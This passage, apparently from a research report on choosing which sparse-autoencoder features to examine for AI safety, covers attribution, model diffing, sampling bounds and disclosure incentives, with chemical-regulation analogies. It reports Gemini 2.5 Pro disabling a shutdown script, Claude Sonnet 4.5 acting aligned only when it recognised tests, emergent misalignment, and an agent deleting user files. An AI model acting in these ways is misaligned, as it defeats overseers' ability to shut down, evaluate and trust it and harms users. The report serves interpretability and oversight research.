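An AI model, GPT-4o, then rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 32 that scored 5, out of 16,384 features in the dictionary. Most of the 100 highest-ranked features had ratings near 5, while the ratings of 100 random features were spread widely. GPT-4o seems to be a reasonable substitute for human raters here, since it gave the same rating as people for over 80% of 500 random features.

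These ratings measure whether a feature's example texts concern safety, so the comparison shows that the ranking finds features on the right subject, but it cannot show that they influence the model's decisions.

The formula also penalises rare features. If $C$ is 100, a feature with activity totals of 100 on preferred answers and 300 on rejected ones scores −0.4, while a feature with totals of 1 and 3 scores only −0.02, despite having the same ratio. The constant sensibly prevents a few chance activations from producing an extreme score, but it also lowers the priority of a feature for a rare danger. The recall filter in *Safe-SAIL* has a similar effect. Researchers looking for rare dangers would need more examples of them, because loosening the filter would let through more noise.

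### Looking near a known feature

Once researchers have found one interesting feature, they can look for others that point in similar directions. They calculate the cosine similarity between that feature's direction and every other direction in the dictionary, then read the labels of the closest ones. This takes little computation and needs no new prompts. Templeton and colleagues found several interesting features this way.

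The method is most useful for collecting the pieces of a split feature. Someone who finds one of the eleven San Francisco features can probably find many of the others nearby, and an investigator monitoring for deception would want the whole cluster of related features. But features can be close because they concern the same subject, even if one contributes to harm and the other to a refusal. A harmful feature's neighbours are therefore worth examining early, but each still needs to be tested separately.

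### Attribution

All these searches find features that are active on a subject. Attribution instead estimates how much each active feature contributes to what the model writes next. Templeton and colleagues calculated it by comparing two possible next tokens, such as "Sacramento" and "Albany":

$$A_i = a_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

As before, $a_i$ is the feature's strength and $d_i$ is its direction. The gradient $g$ is a list of numbers describing how the model's preference for the first token over the second would change if its activations moved slightly. The product $d_i \cdot g$ is the change in preference for each unit of the feature's strength.

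Suppose one feature has a strength of 20 and each unit adds 0.01 to the preference, so its attribution is 0.2. Another has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5, so its attribution is 2. Sorting by strength would rank the first feature higher, although the second contributes ten times as much.

Researchers can measure a feature's effect more directly by switching it off and running the model again, but this takes a separate run for every active feature at each token. Attribution estimates all of these effects with a single gradient calculation. In the examples Templeton and colleagues studied, the two measures had a correlation of 0.8.

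In one example, a short text has John say he wants to be alone, and then continues "John feels". The researchers looked for the features that made the model prefer "sad" to "happy". The two features with the highest attribution represented wanting to be alone and sadness. The most active features included less helpful ones for the word "alone" and for "be" in phrases such as "want to be".

Attribution made an even bigger difference in the question about Kobe Bryant and the state capital. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with three of the ten most active. The features for California and Los Angeles were both in the top five by effect but ranked 97th and 162nd by activity, so few people reading down a list sorted by activity would reach them.

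The researchers then checked whether attribution was just finding features related to Bryant. They asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which should lead to "Boston". The features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect, as expected if attribution reflects the question being asked.

Templeton and colleagues got less informative results on some other prompts. Sometimes the top features were about trivia questions in general, or represented only the input or output words. They suspect that in these cases the relevant computation took place in layers their SAEs did not cover.

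Attribution is also harder to apply to the behaviour that safety researchers care about most. The choice between "Sacramento" and "Albany" happens at one token, but a model that conceals a mistake may do so over several paragraphs. An investigator has to find a point where the behaviour depends on a few words, such as the start of a false statement, and could choose the wrong one.

### Whether search scores predict effects

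People often find a feature because its activity goes along with some behaviour, and then steer or remove it in the hope of changing that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether this works. They found that the scores used to find features this way can be very misleading about the effects of steering or removing them.

Suppose two features are always active together, but only the second affects the output. In a statistical analysis, the first feature would have a perfect relationship with the output, yet increasing it would change nothing. Analyzing more text would not help if the two features never appeared separately. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Observations show only how the output changes along the directions in which activations naturally vary, so they generally cannot determine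 the effect of steering activations in other directions.

They then tested four language models on eleven simple tasks, including capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure effects. They predicted how switching off each selected feature would change the probability of the correct answer. They made one prediction with a linear probe, a simple statistical model of how the feature's activity relates to the output, and another with the gradient, as in attribution.

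| Model | Gradient predicts the right direction | Probe predicts the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's results look strangely bad next to a coin toss, which would be right half the time. This is partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong whenever there was a change. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, but many features had their effect through earlier tokens. In the first three models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the features even though the gradient predicted a noticeable one. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

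For ranking, the more relevant test is which method finds the most influential features. In 28 comparisons, the researchers steered candidate features up to their highest natural strength to find the one with the largest effect. Attribution had ranked that feature first in 16 cases, a more sophisticated statistical score in three, and the probe in one. In every model and task, attribution also chose better groups of up to ten features than the probe or simple correlation did. It beat the more sophisticated score in three of the four models.

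In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the feature with the highest statistical score barely changed this, but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely.

Attribution reliably estimates a feature's effect only for fairly small changes in the feature's strength. At five times a feature's highest natural strength, the measured effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. Templeton and colleagues used that strength to make Claude 3 Sonnet write unsafe code, so attribution could not have predicted the size of such effects.

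These results favour using statistical searches to make a shortlist, attribution to rank it, and interventions to test the top features. The evidence comes from tasks with short, known answers, so the advantage might be smaller for long conversations. A feature with a large effect is also not necessarily harmful, since the features that contribute most to a refusal would rank highly too.

### Working back from a troubling transcript

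Investigators can also start with a transcript in which the model behaved in a worrying way. They look for important features that were active in it, then use those features to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the behaviour arose. Anthropic describes this as its usual approach, and it found the features in the Claude Mythos Preview cases this way.

The approach has a large advantage over searching by subject, because the investigator already knows that something bad happened. The difficulty is the number of activations, which would reach 100,000 for a 1,000-token answer if 100 features were active on each token.

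Turn-averaged SAEs, which Anthropic described in June 2026, reduce this number to 100 by breaking down the average over a whole turn. The researchers trained one on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared it with an ordinary SAE. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The ordinary SAE's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was related to wrong answers in number puzzles.

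In the AI judge's tests, the turn-averaged features were better than the ordinary features for describing a turn but worse for identifying it. The ordinary features often contain particular phrases from the text, which help identify the turn but are less useful for understanding what the model was doing.

Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and neither test measures whether an investigator finds a harmful feature sooner. Averaging could even hide a harmful feature, since a model may need only a few tokens to run a destructive command. If a feature is active on only five tokens out of 1,000, its average is 0.5% of its strength on those five. Investigators could use the averaged features to choose which turns to read, then ordinary features to find the important moment, but they should not discard a turn because its average looks harmless.

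### Comparing a model before and after training

Comparing two versions of a model can find features that changed during training. This is useful because every capable model has features for deception and crime, and the comparison gives lower priority to those that are equally active in both versions.

The best-known example concerns emergent misalignment. In early 2025 researchers found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. A team at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. In outline, they:

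1. ran the same prompts through the model before and after the narrow training, and used one SAE to break down the activations of both versions;
2. ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased;
3. steered the model with the top-ranked features to see which affected its behaviour.

The most influential feature was for what they called a "toxic persona", and it was active on text about morally dubious characters. Steering the original model towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the retrained model away from it reduced them. This is much stronger evidence than a worrying label, because the feature changed along with the behaviour and could also cause or suppress it. The finding also suggests why training on insecure code could affect unrelated conversations. The training seems to have strengthened a general character as well as a programming habit.

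The comparison needs an earlier version of the model, and a problem that version already had would not stand out. An SAE trained only on the original model may also lack a feature for something the new training created. Anthropic found that post-training can change what a feature does without changing how often it is active. A ranking by activity would miss such changes, but running attribution on both versions could catch some of them.

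### A simple value formula

These methods give separate lists, and researchers still have to decide how to divide their time among them. A rough way to compare features from different lists is

$$V = \frac{p\,H}{c}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the feature matters for safety, $H$ is the harm that researchers could avert by knowing that it does, and $c$ is the cost of checking. $H$ can be much smaller than the harm the feature might do. If the developer already blocks every route to that harm, or could not act on the finding, knowing about the feature averts little.

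All the numbers in this example are invented. $H$ is in arbitrary units of harm, and $c$ is in hours of work.

| Feature | $p$ | $H$ | $c$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: labelled "biological weapons", found with a targeted prompt | 0.5% | 10,000 | 40 | 1.25 |
| B: no clear label, much more active after the latest training | 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| C: labelled "trying another method", high attribution when an agent deleted a user's files | 40% | 100 | 4 | 10 |

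Researchers should examine C first, then B, then A. Ranking them by worst possible harm would reverse this order. C comes first despite its harmless label because there is already evidence that it contributed to damage, and because rerunning one transcript with the feature switched off takes little effort. A is unlikely to indicate a problem because most models have such a feature and use it when they read about the subject or refuse a request.

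The ranking depends heavily on the guesses. If the chance that A matters were 5% instead of 0.5%, its value would be 12.5 and it would come first. Few people could tell by looking at a feature which of those two probabilities is closer to the truth. When the possible harm is very large, researchers should rank the features using several plausible values of $p$ and give some priority to any feature that comes first under at least one of them.

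Records of past checks could make the guesses less arbitrary. If researchers had fully examined 400 features that became more active after training and 20 had mattered, 5% would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next such feature matters. Nobody seems to have published success rates like this for any of these search methods. Developers could collect them with little extra work by recording how they found each feature and what the examination showed, including when it showed nothing.

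The formula also shows why funnels begin with quick tests. Suppose a one-hour test could clear 90% of features like A and never cleared one that mattered. Researchers would spend one hour on every feature and the full 40 hours on a tenth of them, for an average of five hours. The value of checking such a feature would rise from 1.25 to 10, the same as C. If the quick test wrongly cleared half of the features that mattered, the value would be only 5. That would still be four times the value of running the full check on every feature, but half of the features that mattered would be marked as safe.

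Researchers would need to recalculate the values as results come in. If C turned out to be one of a dozen nearly identical features, checking it would tell them much about the others and lower the value of examining each separately. The formula also cannot rank features that no search has found, because nobody has an estimate of $p$ for them. Researchers could get that estimate only by examining a random sample of those features.

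## What is owed to the features nobody examines

Screening as strict as the EPA's would leave 99.7% of the live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary unexamined. Researchers could treat these features as suspect, ignore them until a concrete problem is traced to them, or search them for surprises. Each approach has supporters, though few support it without qualification.

### Treating every feature as suspect until cleared

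Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool for this. Ordinary tests cover only the situations that testers think of. With a complete list of features, researchers might be able to show that a model has no mechanism for deception in any situation.

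*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the same hope and calls it a "vague, highly speculative idea". Neither work argues that developers should hold back a model until someone has cleared every feature. But justifying a claim that a model will never lie would require something close to clearing them all.

At one working day per feature, one person would need about 47,000 years to examine every feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which covers a single layer. Olah suggests some ways to reduce the work. Features may come in families, such as features for the same word in many languages, and the same features may recur in different models. AI systems could also do much of the examining. If an AI agent could assess a feature properly for $10 (an invented price), the whole dictionary would cost $117 million, which a large developer could afford. But Olah worries about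 relying on AI to audit AI, because the audit might fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

More money would not solve the problem of hazards missing from the list. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete, and harm can also come from combinations of features that look harmless individually. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* expresses doubt that checking every feature is a good strategy unless a strong version of the theory behind features is true. If some of a model's behaviour does not break down into features, researchers could clear every feature in the dictionary and still miss a danger.

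### Starting from a concrete problem

Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on SAEs for much of 2024 and then largely turned to other work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an experiment that contributed to this decision. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with different jailbreaks.

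A linear probe applied directly to the model's activations was almost perfect, even on jailbreaks unlike those in its training set. A classifier that used about 20 SAE features did well on prompts like those in its training set but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe applied only to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

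*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which set out the team's new approach in December 2025, recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that tracks progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. In one of its examples, a test of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would let users shut it down, the model sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. The team did not need to examine any features to investigate this behavior. It read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

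In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Investigators would ask why a model took a particular harmful action, without trying to prove that the model is safe in general. According to the post, interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise, which is a direct argument against trying to show that every feature is harmless.

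This approach takes little effort because researchers examine a feature only when they have a reason to. But it could miss a hazard that has not caused visible trouble. Another example in *A Pragmatic Vision* shows how easily that could happen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They investigated because a score of zero looked suspicious, and they might not have done so if the score had been less surprising.

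The team still looks for unexpected problems, but mostly in models' behaviour. A later update, listed on team member Engels's profile page, reports that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between models. These agents, too, can find a difference only if it appears in the transcripts they read.

### Exploring for unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that SAEs have done badly on tasks that don't suit them. Results were good in studies where the researchers did not know which concept they were looking for, and disappointing where they had chosen one in advance. One of the disappointing studies used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and SAE features did not outperform a classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

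One of these studies examined how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested the model had planned its rhyme, and further experiments confirmed it. Someone who believed the model improvised its rhymes would have had little reason to test for "rabbit" at that point.

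Other researchers applied SAEs to the human preference data that developers use to train models. They looked for features of the answers that predicted which one people would prefer, and found that people often preferred toxic answers. This is a safety problem that a developer could act on.

Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable feature does less damage in this kind of work. Once researchers have used an SAE to find a candidate concept, they can test it without the SAE. For example, they can mark every news headline that contains the concept and check whether those headlines get more clicks. If the feature was misleading, they have wasted one test.

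Researchers can't examine millions of features, so they need some way to choose among them. In these studies, they chose using an outcome or a text that already interested them. This keeps the work manageable but leaves out any feature unrelated to what they measured. For example, they would miss a hidden trigger that never appeared in the data.

Google DeepMind's team disagrees with Peng and colleagues less than its change of direction suggests. *A Pragmatic Vision* calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" and says the team reduced its SAE work because the field was investing too much in them. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that safety needs a portfolio of methods. It seems reasonable to spend most of the effort on concrete problems and some on exploration, but neither kind of work would show how much danger remains among the features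 nobody has examined.

### What a random sample can prove

A random sample can put an upper limit on that danger. Suppose a share $s$ of live features would concern an examiner. If researchers draw $n$ features at random from a large dictionary, the chance that none of them is of concern is about $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

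$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 3,000 features, the limit is about 0.1%. If the true share were higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would be clean. But 0.1% of 11.7 million is about 11,700 features. The last column below is based on one person spending a full working day on each feature.

| Features examined, none of concern | Upper limit on the share | Features of concern that could remain | Working years |
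|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 116,000 | 1.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11,700 | 12 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,170 | 120 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. A sample of manageable size can rule out the possibility that a dictionary is full of dangerous features, but it is nearly useless for ruling out a single one. To have a 95% chance of drawing one particular feature, researchers would have to examine 95% of the dictionary, or about 11.1 million features.

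The calculation also assumes that examiners always recognise a feature of concern when they see one. If they recognise only a share $r$ of them, the limit becomes

$$\frac{s_{\max}}{r}$$

An examiner who recognises half would have to raise the limit from 11,700 features to about 23,400, and one who recognises a tenth, to about 117,000. If nobody knows $r$, a clean sample gives no reliable limit.

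Researchers could estimate $r$ by secretly adding features known to contribute to harm and counting how many the examiners catch. Known features would probably be easier to recognise than an unfamiliar hazard, so the estimate would be optimistic. The method of examination also matters. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga says automatic labelling is still poor but likely to improve. Even an accurate label would not have warned an examiner that the "peaceful" direction made Claude Mythos Preview more destructive.

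Sampling only live features can also miss hidden triggers. A feature that responds to a secret phrase found once in 100 million tokens would be inactive on about nine in ten samples of ten million tokens, so it would usually count as dead. Researchers worried about such triggers would need to sample dead features too, and test them by steering because there would be no example texts to read.

A simple random draw also gives a feature that is active all day the same weight as one that is active once a year. Smith and colleagues point out that the average interpretability score of randomly chosen features can look good even if the most frequently active ones make little sense, so they explored weighting the scores by frequency. Researchers could also draw a second sample in which frequently active features are more likely to appear. If they found no features of concern in it, they could put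 an upper bound on the share of all activations that come from such features. The unweighted sample would still be better for rare features.

Random samples would also show whether a ranking method works. If 3,000 top-ranked features included 30 of concern and 3,000 random ones included none, the method would clearly be working. If both groups included 30, it would have done no better than random selection.

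### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

A developer may prefer not to examine its model's features if a worrying result would create legal obligations. Suppose a check costs $100,000 and has a 2% chance of finding a problem. Reporting and fixing the problem would cost the developer $20 million, but finding it early would save $4 million in later losses. On average, the developer would lose $420,000 by checking. If fixing the problem also prevented $500 million of harm to other people, the check would be worth $10 million to them on average. These numbers are invented, but the conflict arises whenever most of the harm would fall on others.

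A larger fine for hiding results makes a company that has found a problem more likely to report it, but it does not remove this incentive, because a company that never looked has no results to hide.

US chemical law contains a duty of this kind. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act applies to any manufacturer, processor or distributor that "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company must inform the EPA immediately, unless it knows the agency already has the information. A measurement that nobody has assessed might not support such a conclusion, so the duty could also give a company a reason to leave its findings unassessed.

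### DuPont and PFOA

The best-known case under this law involves PFOA, which DuPont had used since 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. According to the EPA's memo on the settlement, DuPont obtained data in 1981 from pregnant workers and their babies showing that PFOA crosses the human placenta, and by 1987 it understood that PFOA in the drinking water of nearby homes exceeded the company's own guideline of one part per billion. Further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed this.

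The EPA received these findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont. In 2004 Bilott also sent blood results from twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an average of about 5 in the general US population. The EPA filed complaints in July and December 2004. During negotiations, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which the agency found three unreported studies of rats that had inhaled related chemicals.

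The settlement of 14 December 2005 covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained under a federal environmental law, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

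The penalty was far below what the law seemed to allow. Daily fines over nearly 20 years would have come to $183.8 million for the placenta data alone. But DuPont could have argued that a five-year time limit applied, which would have cut the maximum for that violation to $16.6 million. It was also prepared to argue that the data merely confirmed earlier animal results and did not conclusively show a substantial risk. The EPA expected to win on the time limit and the importance of the data, but it cited these uncertainties as a reason to settle for less.

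DuPont did carry out tests, so the case is evidence that companies may hide bad results, but only indirect evidence that they may avoid getting them. Still, the reporting violations all concerned information DuPont had. If it had never tested its workers' blood or its neighbours' water, it could not have violated section 8(e) by withholding the results.

Regulators can encourage companies to look for risks by offering leniency. In 1991 the EPA announced a programme that let companies search their files for unreported risks and settle past violations. In the later DuPont case, the company claimed that the programme's terms excused it from reporting the contaminated water, and the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. The EPA worried that it might recover nothing for that violation. An amnesty for AI developers would need clear terms on which findings it covers and when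 it ends.

A more direct solution would be for a regulator to require a developer to examine a random sample of features drawn by an outside evaluator. The developer could not then reduce awkward findings by choosing where to look. It could still examine the sample carelessly, so the evaluator would need to include some known features of concern.

### What AI laws require after an interpretability finding

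California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for developers of the most capable models. None of these rules requires developers to report a feature simply because someone has found it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the incidents it defines involve actual harm, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. The definition closest to interpretability covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Feature activity could help show that a model had deceived its developer, but a deception feature without the behaviour would not be a reportable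 incident under this definition.

The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer that publicly denied a dangerous mechanism could therefore break the law if it had strong evidence of the mechanism, but would face less legal risk if it had never looked. This gives developers a reason not to look, as section 8(e) does for chemical companies.

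New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to report safety incidents, but within 72 hours. A worrying feature with no incident would not trigger this requirement.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it could reach further. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents and to update a model's safety report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. An interpretability finding could provide those grounds if backed by good evidence about behaviour, but a worrying label alone probably would not. Signatories also commit to evaluating their models even if they don't suspect a problem, which makes ignorance a weaker defence. But the code gives them considerable choice of methods and does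 not require them to work through a dictionary of features.

### An institution that stopped assessing everything

The US National Vulnerability Database lists publicly reported security flaws in software. For years its staff tried to analyse every flaw, adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. In early 2024 they fell far behind, and they could not clear the backlog. On 15 April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database, stopped trying to analyse every flaw.

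Reports of flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and reports in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Staff analysed almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but NIST (2026) says this was still not enough. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at the institute, told a conference on the day of the change that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

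The database still lists every flaw, but its staff now prioritise analysing those that meet certain criteria. The rest are labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". The institute also decided to move all backlogged flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, which staff will analyse only as resources allow. None of the backlogged flaws were in the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, because staff had always dealt with the catalogued ones first.

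NIST admits that its criteria may miss some flaws with a serious impact. Users can therefore email to request an analysis of any low-priority flaw, although NIST does not promise to do it by a particular date. This gives people who use unusual software a way to correct a ranking based on what matters to most users, provided someone knows enough about the flaw to ask.

Developers could copy much of this for features. They could keep every feature in the dictionary, mark which ones are unassessed, and let outside researchers request an examination. For a feature that nobody has examined, a label such as "not scheduled" is better than "low risk" because it describes the state of the work without suggesting that the feature is safe.

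The comparison is imperfect because a flaw enters the database after somebody has identified it as a security problem, while most features are probably harmless. It is therefore easier to defend leaving a feature unassessed than a reported flaw. Software users, however, can often learn about a flaw from the product's maker or the person who reported it. Outside researchers can examine the features in open collections such as Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope themselves, but they cannot ask for a feature in a private dictionary to be examined unless the developer first tells them it exists.

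## Reporting findings whose meaning is unknown

A developer that marks a feature as unassessed still has to decide what to tell people about it. Readers may take a worrying finding as a warning even when nobody knows what it means. In November 1959, for example, the US government announced that it had found a weedkiller in cranberries, and the market for them collapsed within days.

### The cranberry announcement

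On 9 November, seventeen days before Thanksgiving, health secretary Arthur Flemming told reporters that two shipments of cranberries had tested positive for aminotriazole, a weedkiller that growers were supposed to use only after the harvest. The FDA had refused to permit any residue on the fruit because the chemical caused thyroid cancer in rats. Flemming urged a halt to sales of cranberries from Washington and Oregon until the industry had a plan to separate contaminated berries from the rest. He added that a housewife who did not know where her cranberries came from should not buy them, "to be on the safe side".

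Supermarkets cleared cranberries from their shelves. By mid-November, sales of fresh cranberries were 63% lower than a year earlier and sales of canned ones were 73% lower, according to *How the Great Cranberry Scare of 1959 Set Off a Thanksgiving Panic* (Little, 2024).

Carl Anthony Online's *A Nation without Cranberry Sauce!* (2014) quotes Flemming's central statement at length. The statement gives no concentration for the residue and no estimate of how much a person would have to eat to be harmed. Flemming also failed to say that nobody knew how much of the crop was contaminated. His warning also covered the 1958 harvest, although the FDA had not tested cranberries that year, according to the New England Historical Society. Shoppers usually could not find out where their berries came from.

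Some of the missing information came later from a toxicologist at American Cyanamid, which sold the weedkiller and had an obvious interest in reassuring people. The Harvard Crimson's *Cranberry Bog* (1959) reported the toxicologist's claim that a person would have to eat 15,000 pounds of contaminated cranberries a day for many years to suffer ill effects. The New York Times, which had no such interest, also thought the harmful amount would be "fantastic".

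Laboratories eventually found traces in only about 1–2% of the fruit they inspected (Vanek Smith and Ma, 2019, *The Great Cranberry Crash Of 1959*). But testing took time, and by the week of Thanksgiving the government had cleared just over 16 million pounds of a 125-million-pound crop. Congress later paid growers about $8.5 million in compensation.

This doesn't mean Flemming should have kept quiet. The residue was illegal, and the FDA soon found that the problem extended beyond the Pacific Northwest. Vice President Richard Nixon ate four helpings of cranberries in public to reassure people, and berries from that batch later tested positive for the residue. Letters to the government ran seven to one in Flemming's favour. The fall in sales is also poor evidence that shoppers panicked, since Flemming had advised them not to buy cranberries if they didn't know where the berries came from.

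Flemming gave people a reason to act without the facts they needed to judge how much it mattered. Newspapers then made his announcement sound stronger. One headline the next day read "Northwest Cranberries Ordered Off Market", although he had only urged a halt to sales.

### Telling people what is in their bodies

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes national figures for chemicals in Americans' blood and urine, along with a standard caution. According to its *Interpretation of the Data*, finding a chemical there does not by itself mean that the chemical causes disease. Only separate studies of exposure and health can show whether it does. Such studies exist for lead, but there are too few for many other chemicals.

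This caution prevents one wrong conclusion, but people who learn that a chemical is in their blood still do not know whether to worry. Researchers who test volunteers therefore have to decide whether to give them their individual results, which is called report-back.

Morello-Frosch, Brody and colleagues (2009), in *Toxic ignorance and right-to-know in biomonitoring results communication*, interviewed 26 people involved in biomonitoring studies, including scientists, ethics board members and volunteers. They describe three approaches to reporting results. In the approach from clinical medicine, researchers report a volunteer's result only if they know what it means for health, for example because it exceeds a level at which doctors would act. Few chemicals have such a level, so volunteers would usually hear only about the group as a whole. In community-based research, volunteers choose whether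 to receive their own results, and researchers explain what they do not know. Advocacy groups also encourage people to publicise their results to change policy.

Brody's group had faced this choice on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. In 1999 it began testing homes for 89 chemicals that can interfere with hormones. Women in the study soon called to ask what the researchers had found and whether it was safe. For some of the chemicals, nobody had published measurements from a home, so the researchers did not know what was typical. They decided to let each woman choose whether to see her results.

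In *Reporting individual results for biomonitoring and environmental exposures*, Brody, Dunagan and colleagues (2014) later drew on interviews from their own studies and six others, and on a workshop of 44 researchers, officials, activists and others. They found that nearly everyone wanted their results and that volunteers were often surprised but not excessively worried. One mother had thought of her family as "lily white and pure" until she read that her daughter's urine contained 19 of the chemicals. She traced them to products such as soaps, fragrances and insecticides.

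Some people also changed what they did. In *Improving Environmental Health Literacy and Justice through Environmental Exposure Results Communication*, researchers interviewed 14 parents who had taken part in a study of metals in Arizona homes, and most said they had changed their household's behaviour. A woman in one of Brody's studies decided to attend a public meeting about emissions from a nearby refinery. According to *Development of personal air pollution exposure report-back materials*, residents near a refinery used their results in a campaign that led a court to limit the refinery's expansion.

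*Participant Experiences in a Human Biomonitoring Study* reports less encouraging findings from a Flemish study. The eleven mothers interviewed were glad to have their results but found them hard to understand. Most did not feel moved to act, and they learned little about environmental health. The researchers blame reports that gave too little context and no easy way to ask questions. Some mothers looked for explanations elsewhere, and others ignored the results.

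This evidence is thin. Most of it comes from interviews, many by researchers who already favoured report-back, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who do not. The samples are also small. Even if none of 14 randomly chosen volunteers had been badly alarmed, the true share could still be as high as 19%, by the same calculation used for random samples of features. The studies give some reason to think that well-explained results seldom cause the alarm researchers feared, but they offer little evidence about how people react to a bare number or a headline.

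### The case for and against disclosure

One argument for disclosure is that people have a right to know what is in their bodies, even if nobody can interpret it yet. Another is that they may reasonably want to act before harm is proven. Morello-Frosch and colleagues note that policymakers in Europe and California used breast milk measurements to encourage the phase-out of certain flame retardants. Waiting for conclusive studies would have meant more years of exposure.

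Disclosure can also help the researchers. While preparing individual reports for the Cape Cod study, Brody's group noticed two homes with unusually high levels of PCBs, a family of banned industrial chemicals, in their dust. Because the researchers knew they would have to explain these results to the residents, they tested the dust again, took blood samples and inspected the homes. An average over all the homes would not have prompted this search. The PCBs probably came from an old floor finish, which turned out to be an overlooked source of them in older homes generally.

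One argument against disclosure is that a result may alarm people. It might also lower the value of a house, stigmatise a neighbourhood or lead someone to seek a treatment they do not need. Results can look more precise than they are. A report gives an exact number, but a single urine sample can be a poor guide to a person's usual exposure to a chemical that leaves the body quickly.

Comparisons can create a similar false impression. When a chemical has no health guideline, researchers often show volunteers how their results rank against other people's. Brody and colleagues warn that a high result may still be harmless, while a typical one may reflect a risk that the whole community shares. Similarly, when a developer flags a transcript because a feature's activity is in the top 1%, the ranking shows that the activity is unusual, but not that it is dangerous.

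The right to know is a weaker argument for reporting features, because a feature is not part of anyone's body. The chance of discovery is a stronger argument, because outside researchers might notice something in a dictionary that its developer had no time to examine, and publishing an existing dictionary takes little work. But if a model's weights are public, identifying the feature that controls refusals would also help people switch refusals off. Developers could reasonably withhold a few such features, publish the rest, and publicly announce only findings backed by evidence about behaviour.

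People also need help with long lists. *Integrating participant feedback and concerns* describes a Houston study that tested silicone wristbands for 1,530 compounds, many of which have no health standard, and asked 31 residents to judge draft reports. *DERBI* (Boronow, Susmann and colleagues, 2017) presents an online tool that produces individual reports for studies of this kind. Such tools make it practical to explain dozens of results to thousands of people, but somebody still has to write what is known about each chemical.

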